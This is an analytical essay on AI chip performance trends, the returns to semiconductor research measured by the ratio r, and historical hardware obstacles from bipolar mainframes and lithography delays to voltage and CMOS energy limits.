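*Defying Moore* used this imbalance to estimate how much smaller transistors alone speed up AI. In its model, going from 12nm to 3nm makes arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit on the chip and each runs 2.2 times as fast. The model holds memory bandwidth fixed, because chipmakers can add faster memory at any node. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds on the 12nm chip, with 64 spent on arithmetic, 35 on waiting for memory and 1 on other delays. On the 3nm chip, the arithmetic takes about 4 seconds but the wait for memory still takes 35, so the task takes about 40 seconds, which is 2.5 times as fast. The article's best case for language models is 2.9 times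 as fast.

The model predicted that the A100 would run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor, the V100, which was fairly close to the measured 2.1. But the 2.9-fold estimate covers only transistors, and real chips get better memory too. From the H100 to the B200, arithmetic on 8-bit numbers sped up 2.5-fold, memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, and the links to other chips doubled in speed.

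These links matter because large models don't fit on one chip. Nvidia's own link on the H100 carries seven times as much data as the standard connection, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of chip performance that includes memory and links as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Peak operations per second have therefore recently understated progress in running agents.

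### Which gains can be repeated

Several items in Dally's table look like changes a chipmaker can make only once. Together, all the items roughly doubled peak performance per chip every year between 2012 and 2024. Without the 32-fold gain from number formats, growth would have been about 52% a year. If manufacturing were the only source of gains left, its threefold improvement over twelve years would amount to less than 10% a year.

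That last figure is too pessimistic, partly because Dally's factor for manufacturing is too low. But number formats are close to their limit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and halving its length twice leaves a single bit. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Dally is more hopeful about using the same bits better. He calculates that spacing the values of a 4-bit number logarithmically cuts the largest rounding error from 33% to 9%, which makes short numbers usable in more places.

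Matrix instructions can also save little more energy. Their overhead is 16% of the useful work, so removing all of it would save at most 14% of the energy. Sparsity has more room to improve. Skipping three of every four multiplications would double peak performance again, if developers can build networks that still work that way. Packages can also keep growing, but each extra die costs about as much to make as the last, so larger packages raise performance per chip more than performance per dollar. In 2024 Dally expected a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined.

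Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argued in *The Accelerator Wall* that, in general, the gains from specialisation run out. They used datasheets for 2,613 processors to model how fast a chip should be, given its transistors, size and power. They then divided each chip's actual performance by this prediction to isolate the contribution of design and software, which they called the chip specialisation return.

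Bitcoin mining shows the pattern most clearly. The best dedicated mining chips did about 600,000 times as many calculations per unit of area as an ordinary processor. The first dedicated chips brought roughly a thousandfold gain. Later ones improved another 600-fold, about 300-fold from better transistors and only about twofold from specialisation. In computer games, graphics chips became 4 to 6 times faster in six years, but their gain from specialisation hardly changed. "Optimization gains are non-recurring," the two researchers wrote in a blog post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects.

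Neural networks were the exception. On reprogrammable chips, the specialisation return for two image-recognition networks had improved up to sixfold within a few years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the improvement to level off as the field matured. They projected that such chips could still speed up by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4, assuming that 5nm would be the last node.

AI chips have since gone well past that range. In bit-operations, the H100 is 8 times as fast as the V100 of 2017, and the B200 is 20 times as fast. The comparison isn't exact, because the projection was for measured speed on reprogrammable chips with a modest power budget, while these figures are peak ratings for much larger chips. The assumption about 5nm was wrong, since TSMC has gone on to 3nm and 2nm.

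The underlying argument has held up better than the numbers. The step from the H100 to the B200 tests it fairly well, because manufacturing barely changed between them. The B200 does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations but has two dies, so each die is only 25% faster. Most of the rest of the advertised gain came from moving to 4-bit numbers.

Two more recent pieces of evidence suggest that designers have not yet reached the limit of what better design can achieve. Nvidia rates Rubin as 2.5 times as fast as the B200 on 4-bit numbers, though both have two large dies. *Defying Moore* describes a specialised design called Galileo that, in its modelling, outperforms the A100 and H100 even on a 12nm process. Modelling is much weaker evidence than a working chip, but if the results are even roughly right, Nvidia's designs of the early 2020s still had plenty of waste to remove.

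### Cheaper operations from transistors that cost the same

Nvidia rates Rubin at 200,000 trillion bit-operations a second, 40 times the A100's roughly 5,000 trillion without sparsity, but Rubin has only 6.2 times as many transistors. Each transistor therefore does 6.4 times as much work, or about 4.5 times using Wing VC's more cautious ratio. If the price of a transistor had stayed flat over the six years between the two chips, this gain alone would have raised performance per dollar by 28% to 36% a year, close to the rates in the longer series.

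Silicon is also a small part of what buyers pay. If a $20,000 wafer holds 60 large dies, each die costs about $330 before defects, just over 1% of the H100's $26,000 price. Even if half the dies were defective, the share would be under 3%. The rest covers memory, packaging, testing, design and Nvidia's profit.

This leaves Nvidia free to change its chips' performance per dollar without changing manufacturing costs. The GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's performance and 1.76 times its performance per dollar, so it must cost about 1.4 times as much, or roughly $37,000. Since it has twice as many dies, the lower price per die contributed more to the improvement (about 1.4-fold) than the faster dies did (1.25-fold). Research on joining dies made such a chip possible, but Nvidia chose the price. Attributing the whole Blackwell improvement to research would therefore overstate what research achieved.

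### Have higher prices in 2026 slowed the trend?

Foundry price rises alone probably made little difference. A 25% increase in wafer prices would add about $170 to the cost of the two dies in a GB200, less than half a percent of the GB200's price.

Memory is a bigger concern. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and in December 2025 a Micron executive called the memory shortage the worst he had seen in 25 years (Epoch AI). If memory makes up 10% of a chip's price, its cost doubles, and the seller passes on the whole increase, performance per dollar falls by 9%, which cancels about three months of growth at 49% a year. The effect would be larger for Google and Amazon, because they pay less profit to a chip designer and memory is therefore a larger share of their costs.

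Epoch AI's series can't yet settle the question because it stops at the end of 2025, after which its sales estimates are incomplete. When Epoch AI extends the series, Google's chips may look more expensive per operation even without a change in the technology, because it plans to include the prices paid by outside customers, who began buying the chips in 2026. Those prices are likely to be higher than Google's own costs.

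Chip performance was still rising in 2026. Between the second and third quarters, the number of Google chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI, so the average chip shipped became about a fifth more powerful. If the ratings for Nvidia's Rubin and B200 chips are comparable, Rubin provides more computation per dollar as long as it costs less than 2.5 times as much as the B200.

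## Measuring the return to chip research

Buyers of AI chips kept getting more computation per dollar even after transistors stopped getting cheaper. But the chip industry also kept spending more on research, so steady progress could hide falling returns. To measure the return to research, r, economists compare how fast a technology improved with how fast research on it grew. For computation per dollar, the usual estimates of r are between 4 and 7 and suggest that it has declined somewhat since 2008. These estimates depend a good deal on what economists measure and whose research they count.

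### The research equation

Most estimates of r rest on an equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, for example FLOP per second per dollar. I is the research done each year, in researchers or inflation-adjusted dollars. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

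β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 0.2, then each time A doubles, the same amount of research produces only 2^(−0.2), or 87%, as much growth as before. If β is zero, research never gets harder, and a constant number of researchers can keep the technology growing exponentially forever.

λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress gets when more people work on it at once. If λ is 1, doubling this year's research doubles this year's progress. It is lower if teams duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. *GATE* uses 0.14 for chip research, at which doubling a year's spending speeds up that year's progress by only about 10%. The evidence behind this number is thin. The modellers took 0.4 from data on a chess program called Stockfish, then multiplied it by 0.35 because extra money brings in less than a proportional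 amount of extra labour.

The ratio r = λ/β is how many times as fast A grows as research input I when both grow at steady rates. A can grow steadily only if A^(−β) × I^λ stays constant, so β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of I. If λ is 1, r is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If λ is lower, a sudden increase in spending takes longer to have its full effect.

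The equation also shows how much more effort each doubling takes than the one before. With λ at 1, the effort needed to double A is proportional to A^β. Each doubling starts from twice the level of the last, so it takes 2^β, or 2^(1/r), times as much effort.

| r | Effort for each doubling, relative to the previous one | Effort for the tenth doubling, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 262,144 times |
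| 1 | 2 times | 512 times |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 3.5 times |
| 7 | 1.10 times | 2.4 times |

Returns diminish in every row, in the sense that each doubling takes more work than the last. But the rows differ enormously in practice, so a forecaster learns little from knowing only that returns diminish.

### When better chips do some of the research

If chips themselves contribute to research, an r of 1 becomes an important threshold, because above it progress keeps speeding up. If AI does all chip research on a fixed budget, then doubling computation per dollar means the budget pays for twice as much research each year. With an r of 5, each doubling needs only 1.15 times as much effort as the one before, so it takes 57% as long.

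If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much effort as the last one and takes just as long. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much effort and takes twice as long, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls a fizzle.

Chip research needs laboratories and test wafers as well as thinking. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the historical r of about 5 is for doubling every input at once, and that doubling only the thinking would achieve less. If thinking and equipment contribute equally, for instance, r for thinking alone is about 2.5. It would fall below 1 only if thinking contributed less than a fifth.

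### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) provide the best-known evidence that chip research has become harder in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divided the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip equipment makers by the wage of a highly educated worker to get the number of researchers the money could hire. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

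They measured output by the number of transistors on a chip, which they assumed grew at a constant 35% a year. This is a continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the number grows each year. It corresponds to a doubling every two years, or about 41% a year in ordinary terms.

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If growth is constant and the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity must fall by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

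The slowdowns in power and cost do not affect this result. The 18-fold figure would be the same if processors had stopped getting faster in 2004 and transistors had stopped getting cheaper in 2012. Bloom and colleagues correctly note that any slowing of Moore's law would strengthen their finding. But their calculation assumes no slowdown, so the 18-fold fall does not measure the slowdowns' effect on research, though some people cite it that way.

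The figure also makes returns seem to diminish faster than they do. An 18-fold increase in research is about 4.2 doublings, while the assumed growth in transistor counts over the same 43 years is about 21.7 doublings. Dividing the growth in transistor counts by the growth in research gives an r of about 5. Bloom and colleagues express nearly the same result as a β of 0.2. Their β for the US economy as a whole is 3.4, which implies an r of only 0.3. They conclude that returns diminish far less in semiconductors than in the wider economy. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly because the industry expanded its research at such a fast rate.

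They repeated the calculation with different ways of counting research. The last column divides their 35% by the yearly fall in research productivity.

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's spending, weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
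| All spending by chip firms, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Research productivity fell at least eightfold on every measure, so the claim that chip research got harder is about as well supported as claims of this kind can be. The Intel row deserves little weight as an estimate for the industry. Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the increase in its spending reflects its growth from a start-up into the industry's largest firm.

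### Computation per dollar

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy estimated r for computation per dollar, the output that AI forecasters need. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, which describes the Full Takeoff Model, he adjusted the spending data from Bloom and colleagues for inflation and added it up over time to get cumulative research input. He then divided the growth rate of computation per dollar by the growth rate of that input. All the rates are continuous.

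| Period | Growth of computation per dollar | Growth of cumulative research input | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Each doubling of computation per dollar took about 10% more research than the last at an r of 7.1, and about 17% more at an r of 4.3. Davidson uses the graphics-chip figure of 5.2 as his central estimate of r today.

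Growth in computation per dollar slowed after 2008, from 61% to 23% a year. Research getting harder explains only part of this, because research input also grew more slowly. If r had stayed at 7.1, input growth of 5.4% a year would have raised computation per dollar by only 38% a year.

Because progress equals r times the growth of input, the slowdown splits into two factors:

- Progress slowed by a factor of 61/23, or 2.65.
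- Growth of input slowed by a factor of 8.5/5.4, or 1.57.
- The rest, 2.65/1.57, or about 1.69, is the fall in r.

The two factors behind the slowdown multiply, so their logarithms give each one's share. The logarithms are 0.98 for the whole slowdown, 0.45 for slower growth of research and 0.52 for the lower r. A little under half of the slowdown therefore came from research growing more slowly, and a little over half from each doubling of research achieving less. With the graphics-chip rate of 28% instead of 23%, slower research growth accounts for 58% of the slowdown and the lower r for 42%.

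The table rests on less data than it seems to. For the first three rows, Davidson took computation per dollar from an existing series at three dates, 1970, 2008 and 2018. If the 2008 reading is too high by a factor of two, which is plausible for a single year's prices, growth after 2008 was about 30% a year and r was 5.5. The value of r for the earlier period would only change from 7.1 to 7.0, so more than half of the apparent fall in r would disappear.

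The graphics-chip row covers 2006 to 2022, but its figure for research growth comes from 2008 to 2018. The row also uses a series for graphics chips in general. Using the series for machine-learning graphics chips, which improved by 39% a year (33% in continuous terms), would raise r to 6.1. Using the series for top graphics chips, the slowest in the earlier comparison, gives 4.3.

### The same research, measured by other outputs

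Dividing the growth rates of other measures of chip progress by the same growth in research gives very different estimates of the return. For research growth, the next table uses Davidson's 8.5% in the earlier periods and his 5.4% in the later ones. The rates of chip progress come from figures in the previous sections, converted to continuous rates, and from the 20% to 30% yearly fall in cost per transistor that Flamm gives for the industry's best decades.

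| Output | Earlier growth | r | Later growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 61% (1970–2008) | 7.1 | 23% (2008–2018) | 4.3 |
| Energy efficiency | 44% (before 2000) | 5.2 | 26% (after 2000) | 4.8 |
| Transistor density | 27% (1970–2008) | 3.2 | 25% (28nm to 7nm) | 4.6 |
| Transistors per dollar | 22–36% (before the slowdown) | 2.6–4.2 | 8% (28nm to 7nm) | 1.5 |
| Clock speed | 27% (1979–2004) | 3.1 | 2% (2004–2024) | 0.5 |

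Measured by density, the return to research rose at first. New nodes arrived more often after the mid-1990s, so density grew almost as fast from 28nm to 7nm as it had over the previous four decades, while research grew more slowly. By this measure, chip research was doing better than ever in the years when people were declaring Moore's law dead. The return fell after 7nm, as density grew by only about 12% a year between 7nm and 2nm, which gives an r of 2.2 if research input kept growing at 5.4%.

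For cost per transistor, by contrast, r fell to 1.5 between 28nm and 7nm and has been close to zero since then, judging by foundry prices.

The energy efficiency row is surprising. Its r would have fallen by 40% if research had grown as fast after 2000 as before, but research grew more slowly, and accounting for that removes most of the fall. However, the dates don't match very well, because research was still growing faster than 5.4% in the early 2000s. If it averaged 6.5% over the whole later period, r would be about 4.0.

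These values are all valid, but each compares all of the industry's research with improvement in a single output. Engineers who worked on leakage, for example, were trying to save power, not to make transistors cheaper. A low r for one output may therefore mean that improving it has become hard, or that researchers have moved on to something more promising. Both were true of clock speed after 2004. A forecaster of AI progress can avoid some of this problem by using computation per dollar, which captures every kind of improvement that buyers end up paying for.

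### Trying 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar has recently risen 49% a year, which is a continuously compounded rate of 40%. Research input is harder to measure because there are no good public totals for these years.

*GATE* estimates that firms spent roughly $100 billion on chip research in 2022, and treats this figure as uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. It starts with research spending of $17.5 billion at Intel, $5.5 billion at TSMC, $5.3 billion at Nvidia, $5 billion at AMD and $3.4 billion at ASML, which makes lithography machines. It then assumes that about a hundred firms do significant chip research, with the second-largest spending half as much as Intel, the third-largest a third as much as Intel, and so on. This adds up to about $90 billion before rounding. Davidson used about $80 billion for the same year.

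If $100 billion a year adds 5.4% to cumulative research input, the cumulative total is about $1.9 trillion. The r for 2023 to 2025 would then be 40/5.4, or 7.4, as high as in the decades before 2008. For r to equal the 4.3 of 2008 to 2018, cumulative input would have had to grow by 9.3% a year, which would have required research spending of about $170 billion a year.

Spending has probably risen since 2022, so 7.4 may be too high. A narrower count of research would lower the estimate much further. Nvidia's research spending grew by 19% a year after inflation between 2016 and 2021. If cumulative research on AI chips grew at that pace, r would be only 2.1. But that count would leave out most of the work on manufacturing, without which Nvidia could not have built its chips.

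Lags also complicate the measurement, because a chip that a customer bought in 2023 depends on research from years earlier. Intel's engineers, for example, were calling for a new insulator nine years before the company put one into production. If the typical lag is five years or more, any jump in spending since 2022 has hardly affected the chips in Epoch AI's data, and the slower growth rate for research input is the right one to use. The extra research would show up in chips around 2030.

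The larger problem is that three years is too short. According to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. With input growing at 5.4%, the first increase gives an r of 3.8 and the second an r of 12. r tripled because buyers moved to a new generation of chips and Nvidia charged less per die for it, not because research became three times as productive in a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate corresponds to an r of 5.7 to 9.4, but it doesn't allow for lags, changes in profit margins or errors in the research figures. At most, these years show no sign yet of r collapsing.

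### Whose research counts

The choice between a narrow and a broad count of research affects every estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues observe that narrow measures often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base, and faster growth in input means a lower r. Davidson considers a broader count that would include all research on computing and electronics, perhaps $400 billion a year, or materials science.

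He suggests that the right count depends on how far ahead one looks. Over a few years, most gains come from fitting existing manufacturing technology to AI, so research on AI chips matters most. Over decades, the industry may need entirely new kinds of hardware, which could come from almost anywhere in physics or materials science.

Estimates also differ in how they convert research spending into research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates growth in spending into higher input prices and more inputs, and only the increase in inputs should count. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages, whereas Davidson adjusts it for general inflation. Wages of educated workers rose about one percentage point a year faster than US consumer prices between 1995 and 2015. If the same was true from 2008 to 2018, dividing by wages would cut the growth of input from 5.4%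 to about 4.4% and raise r from 4.3 to a little over 5.

Chipmakers also benefit from research that doesn't appear in the semiconductor industry's accounts, such as university physics and advances in software and optics. Bloom and colleagues argue that such spillovers can't explain their result, because free help from other fields would make chip research look more productive, and they found the opposite. This is a good defence of the claim that research got harder, but a weaker defence of any particular value of r. If outside help grew faster than the industry's own research, total input grew faster than the data show, and the true r is lower than 5.

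### Harder ideas or worse firms?

Intel spent far more on research than any other company in the data Bloom and colleagues used, and later fell behind TSMC. The blog Nintil therefore raised the question of whether ideas were getting harder to find or Intel was getting worse at finding them. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold and AMD's 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, the benchmark scores of AMD's processors rose about sixfold, compared with 1.5-fold for Intel's.

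AMD's record is less impressive than it looks, because AMD was catching up from a weak position and could learn from what Intel had already done. It also paid TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC's research spending doesn't appear in AMD's research budget.

To get around this, Nintil left out Intel and every other chip designer and counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, whose job is to make transistors smaller. Their research spending rose more than 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8.1-fold after dividing by wages. Nintil concluded that the original finding stands, since 8.1 is close to the lowest estimate from Bloom and colleagues.

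The match is partly a coincidence. The estimate from Bloom and colleagues covers 43 years and Nintil's covers only 20, so research productivity fell about twice as fast in Nintil's estimate, by roughly 10.5% a year. That implies an r for transistor counts of about 3.3. But TSMC was a young company in 1995 and took over work that other firms had done, so its growth exaggerates the industry's. Intel's troubles don't explain the fall in research productivity, though they may have made it look steeper in some estimates.

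### Were researchers aiming at something else?

Another objection is that chip researchers care about much more than transistor density, and after 2004 they had a particularly good reason to work on power. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts the point but doubts that research productivity was constant even after allowing for it. For productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at density would have to have fallen from all of it in 1970 to about 5% in 2015.

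Clancy is surely right about that, but a smaller shift would still raise r. If half of research now has other goals, effort on density has risen ninefold since 1971, not 18-fold, and r rises from about 5 to nearly 7.

Clancy also discusses whether we should expect exponential progress at all. Suppose a cook invents one new recipe a year. With 10 recipes in the book, that is growth of 10% a year, and with 100 recipes it is 1%. The growth rate has fallen tenfold, even though inventing a recipe is no harder than before. Clancy answers that many growth models predict steady exponential growth from constant effort, because researchers' tools improve along with everything else. He adds that people have come to expect steady percentage gains.

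In the research equation, a constant number of recipes per cook corresponds to a β of 1 and an r of 1. Chip researchers did far better, with an r of about 5. A year of research added many more transistors to a chip in 2014 than in 1971, but the percentage gain was smaller.

### What the data cannot separate

Erdil and colleagues call dividing one growth rate by another the naive method, and they recommend it only for rough estimates. The research equation has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so a proper fit needs the level of technology at four or more dates, but Davidson's long series covers only three dates.

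More data would not necessarily help. When technology and research both grow exponentially, they move together so closely that no statistical method can distinguish a high λ with a high β from a low λ with a low β. Erdil and colleagues found a severe case of this problem in data on US productivity. Productivity and research had a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data were about as useful for separating the two parameters as three independent observations. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82.

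The ratio of the two is easier to estimate. If research has any effect, r for the US economy is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. But Erdil and colleagues find that in many fields, adding research to the model doesn't significantly improve its fit over assuming that technology improves with time regardless of research. Nobody believes that chips would have improved without research, but the data can't show how much slower they would have improved with half as much of it, which is what r is supposed to measure.

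Chip output, among other things, rose enormously alongside research. Manufacturers learn from making chips, so some of the progress these estimates attribute to research probably came from practice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI software, where researchers and computing power grew together and some apparent gains from better algorithms may depend on larger computers.

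A clean test would need research to speed up or slow down while everything else stayed the same. Research growth did slow in the 2000s, but voltage stopped falling at about the same time. The decomposition assigns nearly half of the later slowdown to weaker research growth only because the equation assumes that research drives progress in this way. Companies may also have held back on research because they saw that further gains would be harder, in which case that difficulty also caused part of the slowdown assigned to weaker research growth.

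## Passable obstacles and physical limits

Estimates of r describe how chips have responded to research so far. Whether they hold for the next few decades depends on what kind of slowdown chips went through, and on how much room physics leaves. People often use the word "wall" for three different things:

- **An obstacle** slows progress on some measure for a while, and then progress returns to about its old rate.
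- **A lasting change of pace** leaves the measure improving, but more slowly than before.
- **A ceiling** is a level that physics won't let the measure pass within a given technology.

Once enough time has passed, comparing growth rates before and after a slowdown shows whether it was a temporary obstacle or a lasting change of pace. New chip technologies often take ten years to arrive, so a reasonable rule is to call a slowdown lasting if the old rate hasn't returned after a decade. Growth rates can't establish a physical limit, because progress also stops when companies lose interest in improving a measure. Establishing a limit requires calculating it from physical laws and stating which technology it applies to.

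### Mainframes and bipolar transistors

The mainframes that IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi released in 1990 were all water-cooled, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*. These large business computers used bipolar transistors, which were fast but needed a lot of current. The alternative was CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all chips today. In CMOS, transistors are paired and one of each pair is normally off, so very little current flows unless the circuit is switching.

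In *The History of the Mainframe*, retired IBM engineers Guadagno, Nasser and Price recall that bipolar performance had slowed to doubling about every four years, while CMOS performance was doubling every 18 months. IBM couldn't afford the factory that the next bipolar generation needed.

Their own figures don't show such a slowdown. The capacity of IBM's largest machines rose from 5 million instructions per second (MIPS) in 1980 to 405 in 1993, a doubling every two years. But these figures cover all the processors in one machine, so IBM may have kept capacity growing by adding processors after individual ones stopped improving quickly.

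IBM's first CMOS mainframe, in 1994, had a capacity of only 66 MIPS, about a sixth of the bipolar machine's. IBM kept selling bipolar machines to customers who needed the speed until CMOS caught up in 1997 (Slegel and Averill 1999). The CMOS machines used about 5 kilovolt-amperes of power, compared with 144 for the bipolar machines. Mainframe capacity then grew from 1,148 MIPS in 1998 to 46,000 in 2010, doubling every 2.3 years. That is close to the old rate, so bipolar power consumption was a passable obstacle that delayed IBM by about four years.

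IBM had the advantage that CMOS already existed and other companies were improving it quickly. Chipmakers today have no comparable technology ready to replace CMOS.

### Late lithography

When toolmakers began developing lithography machines that used 193nm light in the 1990s, experts expected another technology to replace them by 2006, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* (2004). The planned successor, which used 157nm light, failed because its calcium fluoride lenses split the light and blurred the image, according to *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (Hofman, 2023), written for the machine maker ASML.

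At a conference on 157nm lithography in December 2001, engineers discussed putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer as an alternative to 157nm light. Water sharpens the image, and manufacturers could keep using their 193nm masks and light-sensitive coatings. ASML had results from a prototype of this method, called immersion, by autumn 2003. Immersion reached volume production in 2006 and improved resolution by 30%. Manufacturers then used repeated patterning to reach the 32nm node and beyond with 193nm light.

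Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines took far longer. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that in the mid-1990s the industry's roadmap called for a new kind of lithography by 2005, and that a consortium led by Intel aimed to have an EUV machine on the factory floor in 2004. ASML shipped its first production EUV system in 2013, and the first products made with EUV appeared in 2019, 14 years after the roadmap's date. ASML estimates that a 7nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older light and nine with EUV.

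Engineers worked around the delay in lithography with almost no loss in density growth. Transistor density grew by 25% a year between the 28nm and 7nm nodes, compared with 27% over the previous four decades.

The delay affected cost per transistor much more than density. The yearly fall in cost slowed from between 20% and 30% to about 8%, partly because foundries had to pay for the extra exposures. The arrival of EUV didn't restore the old rate of improvement in either measure. Since 7nm, density has grown by only about 12% a year and cost per transistor has stalled. The slowdown in cost has therefore lasted for over a decade.

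### Flash memory turned on its side

Flash memory stores data as electrons trapped in cells. Manufacturers used to arrange the cells in a flat layer and shrink them, but at around 15nm each cell held only a few electrons and disturbed its neighbours, according to SemiWiki. Jones (2015), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law*, estimated that the cost of a cell fell until the 16nm node, when patterning such fine lines made wafers much more expensive.

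By 2013, Samsung had begun mass-producing flash with cells stacked vertically (Engadget, *Samsung ships first 3D vertical NAND flash, defies memory scaling limits*, 2013). To make it, a factory deposits dozens of thin films, etches deep holes through the stack, and fills the holes to form cells at every layer. Film thickness sets the size of a cell in one direction, so the factory no longer needs the finest lithography.

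Samsung's 16nm flat chips stored 1.11 gigabits per square millimetre and its 32-layer chips stored 1.86, SemiWiki reports. Each layer therefore held about a nineteenth as much per square millimetre as the flat chip, so the electrons in the layered chips had far more room. The 64-layer version stored 3.97 gigabits per square millimetre, so doubling the number of layers slightly more than doubled the density.

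The savings took longer. Micron's cost per bit was 30% lower with 32 layers of memory cells than with flat cells, but Toshiba needed 64 layers to get its cost per bit below that of its flat chips.

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) report in *NAND Flash Monopoly Broken* that density rose about 30% a year and cost per bit fell about 21% a year from the introduction of vertical flash to 2023. Flash export prices had fallen 27% a year between 2005 and 2011. Prices and costs aren't the same, but the comparison suggests that flash recovered most of its earlier pace of cost decline.

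The recovery may have been temporary. Patel and colleagues reported that Micron expected later declines in the low to mid-teens, and that manufacturers had nearly exhausted most ways of packing in more bits. If Micron was right, vertical stacking sustained flash's progress for about ten years before a lasting slowdown.

Processor makers can't easily copy this approach. One set of etches forms flash cells on every layer, whereas each layer of logic would need its own complicated patterns. Most flash cells are also idle at any moment, while a second layer of busy logic would roughly double the heat the chip has to get rid of.

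### Supply voltage

Supply voltage has fallen more slowly since about 2005. IBM's 1998 mainframe processor ran on 1.9 volts, and fast chips ran on 1 to 1.2 volts by the mid-2000s. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the current figure at roughly 0.7 volts. If supply voltage was 1.1 volts in 2005, it fell by about 7.5% a year from 1998 to 2005 and by about 2.5% a year after that. From 1.1 volts, Dennard's rules would have brought it down to about 0.06 volts eight nodes later, at the 5nm node.

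The slowdown in voltage reduction has lasted two decades. The small reductions still helped, because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from 1.1 to 0.7 volts cuts that energy by about 60%.

Leakage stopped the earlier decline in voltage, and it also limits how much further voltage can fall. How low it can go depends on how fast the chip has to be. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, below which a transistor can't switch properly. Some circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages they take so long to finish that leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. One estimate puts the minimum for practical chips at 0.5 volts, and Holt similarly wrote that performance suffers badly below that level.

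Lowering the supply voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy. Lowering it to 0.2 volts would cut the energy by 92%, but the chip would be much slower, so a buyer would need many more chips to do the same work. Lower voltage alone can therefore probably cut the switching energy of fast CMOS chips by at most half.

### The failures people forget

Histories of chipmaking tend to feature the obstacles that engineers overcame, although there were also many failures. This makes the next obstacle look easier than it may be.

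VerWey reports that in 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for the next generation of lithography, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. None of those three reached volume chip production, though Nikon worked on electron beams until 2005. That year, one conference speaker predicted that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." The industry also never moved to 450mm wafers.

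A broad count of research spending includes the money that companies lost on X-rays and electron beams, so estimates of r based on it already reflect some of the cost of backing several routes when only one or two will work. These failures therefore don't mean that such estimates are too high. An estimate that counted only spending on the winning technology would make research look too productive.

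A list of obstacles written before the outcomes were known gives a fairer measure of how often the industry overcomes them. In 1998, Thompson and colleagues published a list of limits that included gate length, insulator thickness and threshold voltage. The industry overcame the first two within about ten years but has still not overcome the third. Three cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they show that the industry doesn't always overcome obstacles.

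The choice of measure can also hide failures. Chip companies first advertised clock speed, then the number of cores, and now the speed of low-precision arithmetic. Someone who looks only at the measure companies currently advertise will usually see rapid progress.

### How efficient can CMOS get?

Ho and colleagues calculated how many operations a CMOS chip could ever perform per joule. In their model, a chip uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

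energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Transistors need at least ten times as much to work reliably, because otherwise thermal noise would flip them too often.

Ho and colleagues estimate the number of switches from the design of a multiplier. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs around 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch during each operation, which gives a minimum of 30 switches. Real chips also need control circuits, so they allow for up to 3,000 switches. They assume each switch charges one wire.

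| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 picofarads | 2 picofarads |
| Average wire length | 12.5nm | 190nm |
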